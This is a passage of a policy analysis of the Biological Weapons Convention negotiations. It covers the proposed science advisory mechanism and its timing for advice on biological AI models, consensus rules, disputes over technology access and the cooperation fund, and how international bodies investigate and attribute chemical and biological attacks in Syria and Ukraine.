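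| Meetings | Four days a year in Geneva | Two three-day meetings a year in Geneva, plus online meetings | As needed, normally with 60 days' notice |
| Who pays | The parties' regular contributions cover the meeting | Regular contributions, including members' costs | A mix of regular and voluntary contributions |
| Product | A broad review every year | Findings and recommendations every year | Advice on one narrow issue |

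The review conference would set broad themes. The Review Group would discuss topics within them and pass its review to the Reporting Committee, which would study the same topics in more depth. All the experts would serve as individuals, and the mechanism could advise the parties but not decide policy.

The draft funds the participation of the Committee's members but does not commit to funding the Review Group's experts. Since August 2026 it has required both bodies to hold their formal meetings in person in Geneva. Experts from poor countries may therefore find it hardest to take part in the Review Group, the body meant to include everyone, unless donors pay for their travel. The October 2025 draft would add three full-time staff to the Implementation Support Unit. Delegates have since agreed that the unit should grow but left the number of posts blank.

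Some of the rules are poorly suited to AI. The draft would draw Committee members from research institutions, universities, biological companies and defence organisations, a list that omits AI companies. A temporary group could bring in their staff, but its members must be citizens of BWC parties, which would exclude an Israeli expert, for example. The Review Group would also have to divide its four days a year between AI and other threats. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures under the treaty must cover threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled ones.

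Outside the negotiations, the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, has run a trial advisory body with AI as a test subject. AI is a demanding choice because the evidence changes quickly and few people know both the models and the biology. But a trial run by academies can test only how scientists work together, not whether governments will nominate good people, pay on time or block unwelcome reports.

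### The disputed clauses

In August 2026 delegates argued for about half an hour over how often the mechanism should report. Russia wanted the Committee's annual reports to go to the review conference because Article XII assigns the review of science to it. According to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a transcript of the debate, Britain replied that saving up five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value. Panama, Singapore and others also wanted advice every year. The next day they settled on a compromise in which the Review Group would report annually to the parties and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation.

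Delegates have not settled what role consensus should play. Under the October 2025 draft, experts would adopt their reports by consensus but include minority views. This is better than forcing them to agree on the science, because a report could state that 20 members consider a type of model dangerous and five do not. But a member who disliked the whole report could still block its adoption. At the February 2026 session, some delegates, including the chair, recognised that scientific judgements differ from political ones. In August, delegates agreed on several paragraphs about the Committee only by leaving out the words "by consensus", and Russia insisted that a related paragraph stay open, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting.

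Delegates have also disagreed about who may create a temporary group. Some wanted only the review conference to have this power, which could mean waiting up to five years, while others would let the annual meeting do it. The October 2025 draft included a faster route, in which the mechanism's chair could propose a group in writing and the proposal would pass unless a state objected. The group's membership would then need approval in the same way, so a single government could block an inquiry at either stage. In August delegates accepted wording that such groups "may be established for a specific time", but they had not settled the wider argument about the annual meeting's powers.

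The debate on conflicts of interest was more practical. Under the disputed paragraph, experts would have to declare any activity that might affect their impartiality or appear to do so. Meyer repeatedly asked whether the expert or the nominating government would face the consequences if the expert lied. Russia argued that a government's nomination was a sufficient guarantee, and India suggested making declarations voluntary. Canada, whose delegate has a scientific background, replied that such declarations are routine in science and are not a punishment. Poland added that the OPCW's advisory board has a similar rule and that Poland had seen no state abuse that rule.

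Canada and Poland have the better argument. Many of the people who know the newest AI models best work for, or own shares in, the companies that sell them. Excluding all these experts would waste their knowledge, but governments should know about their ties when reading their advice. A declaration of interests is useful even if nobody can punish a false one. It would be more useful if experts made it before appointment, as France suggested, and kept declaring their interests throughout their terms, as Peru suggested.

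Most delegations that spoke about membership wanted the text to require fair geographical representation and gender balance. The United States wanted neither. Niger asked for wording that would guarantee a representative membership, not just encourage one, and Uganda argued that countries with frequent outbreaks should take part when experts discuss them. Fair representation will be hard to organise in any case. The BWC has only three regional groups, dating from the Cold War, and Russia has declared itself a "Group of One", according to an August 2025 report by CBW Events. Few diplomats would choose to divide 25 seats among these groups.

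Guthrie worries that delegates are regulating the reports too tightly. He observes that many of them imagine that officials ask a question, scientists answer it and officials act. In practice, the answer depends heavily on how officials phrase the question, and the scientists may know that the officials have asked the wrong one. For example, a group told to assess whether chatbots can explain how to grow anthrax might think that design software deserved more attention. Under the August 2026 text, the Review Group could take up such a topic only with the parties' approval.

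### When the advice would arrive

Suppose the next review conference ends in mid-December 2027 and a developer releases a new class of biological AI model in January 2028. (The parties have not yet set the conference dates, but the last three conferences all met in November or December.) Suppose also that the parties keep meeting every December and hold the following review conference in December 2032.

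Under the present system, a government could invite an expert to speak at the December 2028 annual meeting, 11 months after the model's release, but nobody would be responsible for preparing joint advice. The parties would next formally review science in December 2032, almost five years after the release.

The draft mechanism would be much faster if the 2027 conference had already made AI and biology one of its themes. Governments would have 60 days to appoint experts, so the Review Group could start work in mid-February 2028. The October 2025 draft also required the list of experts to circulate 45 days before the group met. If governments took the full 60 days, the two periods would total 105 days, although the same draft called for a meeting within 90. Either way, the group could meet by about the end of March. The Committee would hold its two meetings later that year, and the parties could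 have its advice by December 2028.

If AI was not on the agenda, the parties would have to approve it as an additional topic. If they approved it at their December 2028 meeting, the Review Group would take it up in early 2029 and the advice would arrive in December 2029.

| | Present system | Draft, AI already a theme | Draft, AI added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert discussion | December 2028, if a government arranges it | February or March 2028 | Early 2029 |
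| Joint expert advice | None | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Joint decision, if annual meetings gain the power to take one | Not available | December 2028 | December 2029 |
| Joint decision, if only review conferences have that power | December 2032 | December 2032 | December 2032 |

These are the earliest dates, and several things could delay them. Under the August 2026 compromise, the Committee's work would reach the parties through the Review Group. Germany had pointed out during the debate that the Committee meets after the Review Group, so the group might not be able to consider the Committee's report in time. If the group had to discuss the findings in person, advice due in December 2028 would be delayed until early 2029.

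A temporary group would examine a subject in more depth but probably would not report sooner. If the Committee asked for one in April 2028 and each of the two written approvals took 30 days, the group would have its members by late June. With the normal 60 days' notice, it would first meet in late August, about three months before the annual meeting. Its members could agree to start sooner, but the OPCW's AI group took about 20 months from announcement to report. At that pace, a BWC group approved in May 2028 would report in January 2030.

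The timetable also assumes that the 2027 conference both creates the mechanism and appoints its members. In February 2026, CBW Events identified a circular problem in one popular proposal, under which the mechanism's chair would compile the list of Committee members before the conference, when neither the mechanism nor its chair would exist. A one-off arrangement could solve this, but without one the parties might create the mechanism in 2027 and have no Committee to run it. Meyer has warned that the parties may need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, rather than wait until 2032.

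Any government could act on the advice immediately, for example by tightening the rules for its own laboratories or AI developers. Acting together is harder. If annual meetings could take substantive decisions, the parties could respond the week they received the report. If only review conferences could, the parties would have to wait four years to act on the advice together or call a special conference, which they have done only once, in 1994.

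## Consensus, access to technology and the negotiations since 2022

The parties to the BWC decide questions of substance by consensus, which means that a text passes if no party objects. A government can therefore let through a paragraph it dislikes without endorsing it, or block one that nearly all the others want. Annual meetings will gain the power to take joint decisions only if no party objects. Since 2022 the parties have been negotiating a package of reforms under this rule, and the disputes that are hardest to resolve concern access to biological technology.

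### How one state can stop a text

The BWC's text sets no voting rule for meetings, and the parties decide by consensus as a long-standing practice. Each annual meeting must adopt its own rules of procedure before it can discuss anything of substance, so a single objector can block it at the start. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, Russia objected to the terms on which outside observers could take part. The parties adopted no rules, and the meetings did little more than arrange the next year's sessions. In December 2025 the chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, paused the meeting for consultations, which lasted 90 minutes instead of the planned 20. About a dozen delegations spoke afterwards, and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

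Russia had already used its leverage to block a larger plan. During 2024, many governments wanted to hold a special conference in 2025 to set up two new bodies early, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia announced an interpretation of the Working Group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share. Thirty-nine states put their own interpretation in writing, but they could not outvote Russia, and the plan failed. By the same account, Iran considerably weakened the results of the 2016 and 2022 review conferences by threatening to block consensus.

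An objector often does not need to block a text openly, because chairs short of time drop disputed paragraphs, a practice Guthrie calls "consensus by deletion". A delegation can also use up the time by talking. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation in December 2025, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted to improve the text or prevent the talks from finishing in time.

States sometimes reach consensus by agreeing on a text with little in it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this happened in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also works by consensus. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open.

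Governments still have good reasons to defend the consensus rule. The BWC has no inspectorate and no practical way to make an outvoted state comply. A conference declaration on the treaty's meaning also carries most legal weight when all the parties share it, and one adopted by 150 votes to five would express only the majority's view. But CBW Events notes that the few governments pressing hardest for consensus in 2025 included some that had recently blocked it. The rule has served other governments too. In 2001 it prevented a number of delegations from continuing the verification talks without the United States.

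At Canada's suggestion, Ambassador Meyer, the Working Group's chair, began rejecting any amendment that only one delegation supported, and told delegates that "consensus here is not a veto". This saves time on drafting, but one state can still block the finished report.

### What voting has done for the chemical treaty

The CWC's parties also try to reach consensus. If they fail, the chair defers the matter for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. In 2018 they voted this way to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they voted 85 to 10 that police may not use aerosols of drugs that act on the central nervous system. Under the BWC's practice, any one of the ten opposing states could have blocked that decision.

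Voting has made the OPCW's politics more openly hostile. In 2018 the parties voted on the yearly budget, which they had usually passed by consensus, and the review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final report. States that lose a vote may also refuse to accept the result. It is hard to say how much of this the voting caused, because the attacks in Syria and Salisbury would have divided the parties under any rule. The OPCW still kept its budget and gained new powers, while the BWC's annual meetings lost three years to an argument about observers. On that record, requiring consensus has done more harm to the BWC than voting has done to the CWC.

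No delegation seriously expects the BWC to adopt majority voting soon, since that change would itself need consensus in practice. The current dispute is over whether annual meetings may make decisions. Some governments insist that only review conferences can, but the 2017 annual meeting set a precedent against them when it adopted the work programme that the 2016 review conference had left to it.

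### The bargain in Article X

States that joined the BWC gave up biological weapons and accepted controls on biology. In return, Article X promises them "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and says that the treaty should not hamper their economic or technological development. The article does not specify how much exchange is enough or who should pay for it. Article III forbids transfers that would help anyone make biological weapons.

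Suppose a vaccine institute orders a large fermenter and the exporting government refuses a licence because it fears the importing country's army will get the equipment. The institute's government sees the refusal as a breach of Article X, while the exporter believes it is obeying Article III. Either may be right, since the same fermenter could help make vaccines or weapons, and the BWC has no body to examine the case. About forty exporting countries coordinate their control lists through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement in which many of the countries that face refusals have no say.

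Sanctions widen the dispute. Iran and other critics use the term "unilateral coercive measures" for economic penalties that a country or group imposes without the Security Council's approval. Some delegations argue that these measures violate Article X. Exporting states reply that each country has a sovereign right to decide whether a sale might help a weapons programme. Both positions have changed little in decades.

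Many developing countries care at least as much about training, laboratories and money. Donors benefit too, because a country that can detect and contain a natural outbreak is also better prepared for a deliberate one. The treaty's database of assistance requests and offers dates from 2011, but several delegations say that few countries use it.

### A new mechanism and a contested fund

The 2022 review conference decided to develop a mechanism for cooperation and assistance. Under the current plan, a Steering Group of up to 20 governments would manage the yearly programme, and an Advisory Group open to all parties would discuss it. Earlier drafts of the wider reform package included a network of laboratories, a network for biosecurity education and a fellowship programme. A fund would pay for projects.

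Governments disagreed over whether contributions to the fund should be compulsory. South Africa said its financial rules made compulsory contributions easier to pay than voluntary ones. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only voluntary payments. Compulsory payments would have made the fund's income more predictable, but the parties would have had to agree on a budget by consensus, and would probably have settled on a very small one. Delegates moved to voluntary contributions, which India described in August 2026 as a concession made in search of consensus.

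They then had to decide who could contribute to the fund. The European Union is not a BWC party, but it was already helping to bring 33 experts from developing countries to that session. The United States objected to contributions from outside the membership, and CBW Events reports that every other delegation that spoke on this wanted to allow a wider range of donors. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not.

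On 19 August the facilitators, Canada and South Africa, split the disputed paragraph in two so that delegates could approve contributions from parties before discussing those from non-parties. Niger refused to accept even a sentence encouraging parties to contribute until the second part was settled, and Germany also wanted the two parts kept together. According to the United Nations transcript, Meyer remarked that, thanks to Niger, the fund now had no contributions from anybody. Niger's position was reasonable, because countries that wanted EU money would have had less to bargain with once the first paragraph had passed.

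Donors and recipients have also argued about control. At the February 2026 session, delegates considered letting a government observe the Steering Group if it supplied more than 10% of the fund's annual target, or more than 20% if it was outside the treaty. Supporters thought donors would otherwise lack confidence in the fund, while critics feared donors would gain too much influence. Delegates had also disagreed for years about whether recipients should pay part of a project's cost. Donors said this would give recipients a stake in sustaining the project, but potential recipients saw it as a barrier. After an Indian diplomat consulted the delegations, they adopted a paragraph on the subject, according to CBW Events.

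Guthrie judges the mechanism by whether it attracts new money. He argues that it will have had no practical effect if donors only send existing aid through a new committee. This is the right test, and delegates rarely discussed it. Excluding the EU would make the mechanism much more likely to fail it.

### Why cooperation and science move together

Governments most worried about new weapons tend to value the science and technology mechanism, while many developing countries put the cooperation mechanism first. Neither group trusts the other to keep negotiating after getting what it wants. The two mechanisms have therefore become politically linked, and CBW Events considers the parties unlikely to adopt one without the other. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

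The link gives both groups a reason to compromise, but a dispute about sanctions can also delay scientific advice on AI. Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum would do more to control biological weapons. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, partly because it contains nothing like Article X, so nobody would have to balance two mechanisms.

In August 2026 Meyer removed sanctions from the main debate and asked India and Norway to work out a text. India borrowed wording from earlier review conferences and from the CWC's article on trade and development. It also proposed that the Advisory Group discuss "opportunities and obstacles" in cooperation, receive voluntary national reports and produce factual reports of its own. Under this proposal, an importing state could put a refused licence on record, but nobody could order the exporter to reverse the decision.

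That seems a fair exchange, since exporters keep control and importers get a hearing they now lack. By the end of the session, delegates had provisionally agreed a paragraph on "restrictions and/or limitations" on transfers and one of its two sub-paragraphs, but left the other open. Afterwards, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) still listed transfer controls among the deeply contested issues.

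### Sixty working days

The 2022 review conference gave the Working Group seven topics: cooperation under Article X, science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for countries attacked with biological weapons, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It also asked the group to recommend how to set up the two mechanisms. The group had 15 working days a year for four years, and the conference encouraged it to finish before the end of 2025, the treaty's fiftieth year in force.

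The group missed that date. In December 2025 it spent five days on a 29-page draft and had only just reached page 21 when the session closed. When delegates insisted on a sentence saying that a future body should finish its work as soon as possible, Meyer replied that they were doing the opposite and threatened to delete the sentence "as a matter of honour". The work went faster in 2026, helped by informal talks between sessions.

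| Session | Share of the draft provisionally agreed at the end | Working days left |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About half | 15 |
| February 2026 | 75% | 10 |
| August 2026 | 93.5% | 5 |

The 2026 figures include text that delegates had accepted only in informal talks. On the first day of the August session, delegations refused to confirm several of these paragraphs, starting with the first. Meyer sent everybody home early and told them to consider whether they wanted to be serious. The percentages also measure the amount of text, not its importance. The issues still unresolved in August included the role of consensus, the powers of annual meetings and parts of the text on sanctions and the fund, and disagreement on any of these could block the report.

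CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in the sessions before August 2026. A week before the August session, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. But other governments were also delaying the negotiations.

| State | Main objections and demands |
|---|---|
| Iran | Equal treatment for all seven topics; discussion of sanctions; repeated amendments that no other delegation supported |
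| Russia | Limits on observers; a clear line between cooperation under Article X and emergency help after an attack |
| United States | No money from outside the treaty's membership; removal of a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that it had supported in 2022 |
| India | Verification that applies equally to every party; care over who finances the fund |

Some of these demands are ordinary bargaining, but one Iranian proposal would do more harm. In December 2025 Iran suggested that new biological work with a significant chemical aspect should fall outside the BWC and be left to the CWC. Guthrie points out that if the CWC's parties applied the same logic to chemistry with a biological aspect, work that involves both would escape both treaties. Toxins are the obvious example because they are poisonous chemicals that living things make. AI tools can already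 help design them.

### What an agreed paragraph is worth

Delegates accept each paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree on the whole document. If they don't, no government has to stand by its earlier concessions, even when 93.5% of the report has been agreed. A completed report would still only make recommendations to the 2027 review conference, where any government could reopen the text.

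The report was still unfinished when the tenth and last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week so that the review conference could act without delay. The annual meeting of parties, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, was due to set the conference dates. It could probably do that even if Russia again prevented a substantive discussion, since the 2025 meeting still scheduled the 2026 sessions.

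Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought the parties would return to where they were in 2021, before they had agreed to discuss verification again. A diplomat pressing for agreement has reason to exaggerate, but the warning is plausible. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure.

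Any agreed reforms would also cost money. Guthrie estimates that the first phase would cost two to three times the BWC's current budget, or perhaps $4 million to $6 million a year. That is far smaller than the OPCW's budget, but many finance ministries refuse any increase in their payments to international bodies.

### AI as the next transfer dispute

The CBW Events reports on the 2025 and 2026 sessions record no dispute about access to AI models or computing power. Delegates mostly treated AI as a subject for scientific review or a possible tool for verification, though Meyer mentioned AI's "important opportunities for scientific and medical progress" when he opened the August session. The old dispute over access to technology could still extend to AI without any change to the treaty, because India's proposed discussion of "obstacles" would let governments complain about being denied AI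 models as well as equipment such as fermenters.

Genetic sequences and the weights of a biological AI model fit Article X fairly well, since both are scientific and technological information. Computing power is harder to place because Article X covers equipment "for the use of" biological agents and toxins for peaceful purposes, and an exporter could argue that an AI chip is too general to qualify. An importer might answer that fermenters also have many other uses, so generality alone should not exclude chips.

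Refusals would also be harder to challenge. Governments license fermenter exports, but companies usually decide who may use their models, so a government can truthfully say that it has denied nothing. For example, a health ministry facing an outbreak might believe it had been denied useful technology because human viruses were excluded from the training data of the genome model Evo 2. Giving vetted laboratories access could help, but exporting and importing states already disagree about which laboratories to trust.

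Governments are already bargaining over biological data elsewhere. WHO members aim to finish their system for sharing pathogens and genetic sequences by May 2027. The system would also give countries fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. A country that supplied sequences could reasonably also ask to use the AI models trained on them.

The cooperation fund could start with uses that raise few security concerns, paying for computer time and training so that public laboratories can track outbreaks or interpret tests with ordinary models. The OPCW's AI group has already proposed pairing states that have advanced AI with states that do not. Models trained on dangerous human viruses would remain contentious, but exporting governments could at least publish the conditions a foreign laboratory must meet, so that a refused applicant would know what to change before applying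 again.

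## Investigating alleged use and naming the culprit

When people fall ill after an apparent attack, governments want to know whether anyone used a weapon, what it contained and who was responsible. Establishing who was responsible, known as attribution, takes different evidence from the other two questions. For example, laboratory tests can detect nerve agent in soil or blood without showing who fired the rocket that carried it.

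It can be hard to establish whether an attack with microbes even took place. In 1984 members of a religious cult in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials suspected poor hygiene among kitchen staff. They learned of the attack about a year later, after the cult's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

Few international bodies have a mandate to name a culprit:

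| Body | Was a weapon used, and which? | Who used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Yes, for chemical, biological and toxin weapons in any country | No explicit mandate |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | Yes, for chemical weapons in Syria | No |
| Joint UN–OPCW mechanism, 2015–2017 | Started from the Fact-Finding Mission's results | Yes, in Syria |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | Starts from the Fact-Finding Mission's results | Yes, in Syria |
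| OPCW technical assistance visit | Identifies chemicals for the state that asks | No, though OPCW experts can support that state's own investigation |
| UN Security Council | Can order an inquiry, subject to veto | Can order an inquiry, subject to veto |

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

The Secretary-General's Mechanism is the only standing arrangement for investigating an alleged biological attack. It grew out of the Iran–Iraq war, when successive UN teams examined Iranian casualties. In 1987 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate when any member state reported a use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons that might violate the Geneva Protocol or customary law. The Security Council endorsed the arrangement the following year in Resolution 620.

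One government's report is enough to start the process. The Secretary-General decides whether to send a team, and no state can veto that decision. But the team still needs permission to enter a country, and in 1988 Iraq refused to let one investigate attacks on its Kurdish population.

The UN has no permanent inspectors for this work. Governments nominate experts and laboratories to a roster, and UNODA calls on them when the Secretary-General opens a case. UNODA can use laboratories that the OPCW already tests and designates for chemical samples. There is no comparable worldwide scheme for biological samples, although Germany and Switzerland have organised trial analyses and workshops to prepare laboratories on the roster.

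Every investigation so far has concerned chemical weapons. Teams in the 1980s confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun, and in 1986 they named Iraq as the user. Missions to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 did not confirm any use. In 2013 Syria asked for an investigation of an attack near Aleppo, then spent months negotiating over access. The team was already in Damascus on 21 August when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta. It found "clear and convincing evidence" of sarin, but its terms of reference excluded identifying who had fired the rockets. But its report gave the compass bearings of some rockets, which outside analysts used to argue about the launch site.

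In the closest biological precedent, a UN expert group in the early 1980s investigated American claims that Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia were spreading fungal toxins as "yellow rain". The group could not reach a conclusion, and other scientists later identified samples of the yellow material as bee droppings. Nobody knows how well the mechanism would perform in a real biological attack, where investigators might arrive weeks after the first infections and would have to rule out a natural outbreak.

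Russia has tried to reopen the mechanism's rules. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that in 2022 a General Assembly committee rejected Russia's resolution for the third time, by 65 votes to 30 with 77 abstentions. Russia said it only wanted willing states to give their views on whether the procedures needed updating. Opponents replied that the procedures already allow for updates, most recently made in 2007, and that the resolution would undermine the mechanism's independence. The mechanism needs to be better prepared for biological investigations, but its supporters can achieve that through training and laboratory tests without reopening the rules that keep it free of vetoes.

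### How the OPCW gained the power to name culprits

The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission to Syria in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but the mission had no mandate to assign blame. In August 2015 the Security Council therefore created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism to identify those responsible, with Russia voting in favour. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas. Russia rejected the findings against its ally, and in October and November 2017 it vetoed proposals to extend the mechanism, which then ended.

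Russia has no veto at the OPCW. At a special session in June 2018, the parties to the CWC voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify perpetrators in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It investigates only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the joint mechanism reached no final conclusion.

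| Attack | Agent | Finding | Time from attack to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | Nearly 5 years |
| Marea, September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | More than 8 years |
| Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | More than 9 years |

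The team's findings can be specific. For one of the Ltamenah attacks, it named the aircraft type, the air base and the model of bomb (quoted in Al-Bab, 2020). In April 2021, after the reports on Ltamenah and Saraqib, the parties suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW.

Some governments still dispute the team's legitimacy. A delegate from Laos, whose remarks appear in The Trench's *OPCW*, said Laos abstained on the organisation's annual report because it rejected the paragraphs about the team. That objection concerns who authorised the work and does not address the evidence about the attacks.

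### Evidence and proof in the Kafr Zeita case

In its fifth report, OPCW (2026), the team concluded that a Syrian military helicopter dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, which landed about 300 metres from a hospital in Kafr Zeita. The gas injured 35 people whom the investigators could name and affected dozens more.

The team could not compel anyone to talk or hand over documents. It reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and consulted nine outside specialists. The most useful object was the cylinder, which the Fact-Finding Mission had obtained in April 2017 and the OPCW had stored. Experts measured it, studied its damage and simulated more than 40,000 trajectories.

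The former Syrian government had maintained that its opponents faked such attacks. The investigators therefore considered whether someone had planted a used cylinder beside genuine victims, or had staged the scene with an empty cylinder, actors and fabricated videos. They checked where and when people had recorded the images. Chemists examined the chloride in the corrosion, the loss of zinc from the brass valve, and a marker of chlorine exposure in the paint. The team found no concrete information to support the government's claim.

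The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is usual for international commissions of inquiry and lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The team does not decide whether a state has broken the CWC or whether a person is guilty. It reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General, and shares evidence with a UN body that prepares files for prosecutors. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that even a firm finding may have no immediate consequence.

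Access came too late to help much. Syria's former government never cooperated, and the new one provided documents only in September 2025. Security and logistical problems then kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita before the investigation ended, although its experts thought the site would yield little after so long. The case relied on the cylinder, which someone had recovered while it was still worth testing.

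### The weapons Assad's government hid

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus two months later with a delegation that, according to the OPCW, included the first member of the attribution team to enter the country. The new authorities promised full access. OPCW staff had a list of more than 100 places that might have belonged to the chemical weapons programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

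In May 2026 the OPCW reported that a team visiting high-priority sites in Syria had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the parties that by August the organisation had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

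The finds prove that the old declaration was false. They may also help with attribution, because investigators can compare recovered bombs and chemicals with fragments from past attacks if someone documents and samples the finds before they are destroyed. A complete account is unlikely. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, said in Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that he did not expect a 100% accurate declaration. The OPCW also had to evacuate its team in March 2026 because of fighting in the region.

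### Tear gas in Ukraine

The 2018 decision lets the OPCW identify perpetrators on its own initiative only in Syria. Elsewhere, a government must request its help. Britain requested help after the Salisbury poisoning. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the nerve agent, and Britain itself accused Russia.

After an incident near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024, Ukraine asked the OPCW to examine samples and the records of how they were collected. OPCW (2024) reported on the case that November, and designated laboratories confirmed that the samples contained CS, a common tear gas. The CWC lets police use tear gas against rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. According to OPCW (2025), a second mission covered three incidents from October 2024. A third report followed in June 2025.

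None of this work established who had dropped the grenades. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* explains that the experts were not trying to trace the grenades' origin. Russia complained of discrepancies and gaps in the chain of custody, the record of who handled each item and when. In 2025 the UK government urged the OPCW's staff to use their existing powers to help identify the perpetrators.

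Ukraine then became the first country to use a less noticed part of the 2018 decision, which lets OPCW experts support a state's own investigation of an attack on its territory, according to *Підозра полковнику РФ через застосування хімічної зброї на Дніпропетровщині* (h.ua, 2026). In results released in November 2026, Ukrainian investigators concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a Russian-made CS grenade on a border guard post near Illinka. According to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026), laboratories identified the chemical, Ukraine named the culprit, and OPCW staff judged that Ukraine's handling of samples and digital evidence met the OPCW's standards.

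Two days after the first reports of the investigation, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander, Colonel Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven CS grenades on border guard positions between September 2024 and January 2025, but he has not stood trial.

Part of the evidence is a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Russia's envoy claimed that the 79-page report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The laboratory results would stand even if the envoy were right about the video, but they could not show who flew the drone. The Ukrainian finding is credible but carries less weight than one from the OPCW's own team would, because Ukraine is a party to the war. It also covers very little of the alleged use, since Ukraine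 counts about 14,000 similar incidents (Meduza, 2026, *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports*).

### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

The BWC gives a state two options if it suspects another of cheating. Under Article V, the parties promise to consult one another and cooperate to solve problems, and any of them can ask for a formal consultative meeting. Under Article VI, a state can complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence. If the Council opens an investigation, all parties must cooperate with it.

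After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia claimed that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American support, which Ukraine and the United States denied. Russia pursued the claim through consultations under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention and a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Secretary-General's Mechanism did not apply because it covers alleged use of biological weapons, and Russia alleged only their development.

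The consultative meeting took place in Geneva in September 2022. The parties had held only one before, in 1997, to discuss Cuba's complaint about crop-eating insects, and it did not resolve the complaint. At the 2022 meeting, Russia presented its questions, Ukraine and the United States answered them, and the parties reached no consensus on an outcome, as Lentzos recounts. The meeting had no inspectors to send and no way to decide whether the answers were adequate.

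Russia then lodged the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its 15 members to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal on 2 November. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

No international body has made a finding on Russia's allegation that Ukraine had a biological weapons programme. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate one. Russia's documents largely described the kind of disease research that the Ukrainian laboratories did openly, and they persuaded few governments. Even so, Russia could keep saying that its questions were unanswered. A credible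 inspection would have served Ukraine better than the abstentions did. Governments worried about false accusations tend to overlook that verification can help clear them.

### Tracing an agent with no known source

Investigators usually trace a microbe by comparing it with samples from known places. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI matched unusual variants in the powder to a flask at an army laboratory in Maryland. A panel of the US National Academies concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not definitively establish where the spores had come from. The FBI's case also relied on laboratory records and the behaviour of its suspect, who died before any trial.

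An agent designed with AI might not match any laboratory's stock. Its unusual features could help investigators rule out a natural outbreak but leave them with fewer clues to who designed it. For now, investigators could probably still identify the natural template, since the AI-written phage genomes of 2025 stayed close to a known virus. But identifying the template would narrow the search very little if thousands of laboratories hold it, and the same is true of a design model that anyone can download.

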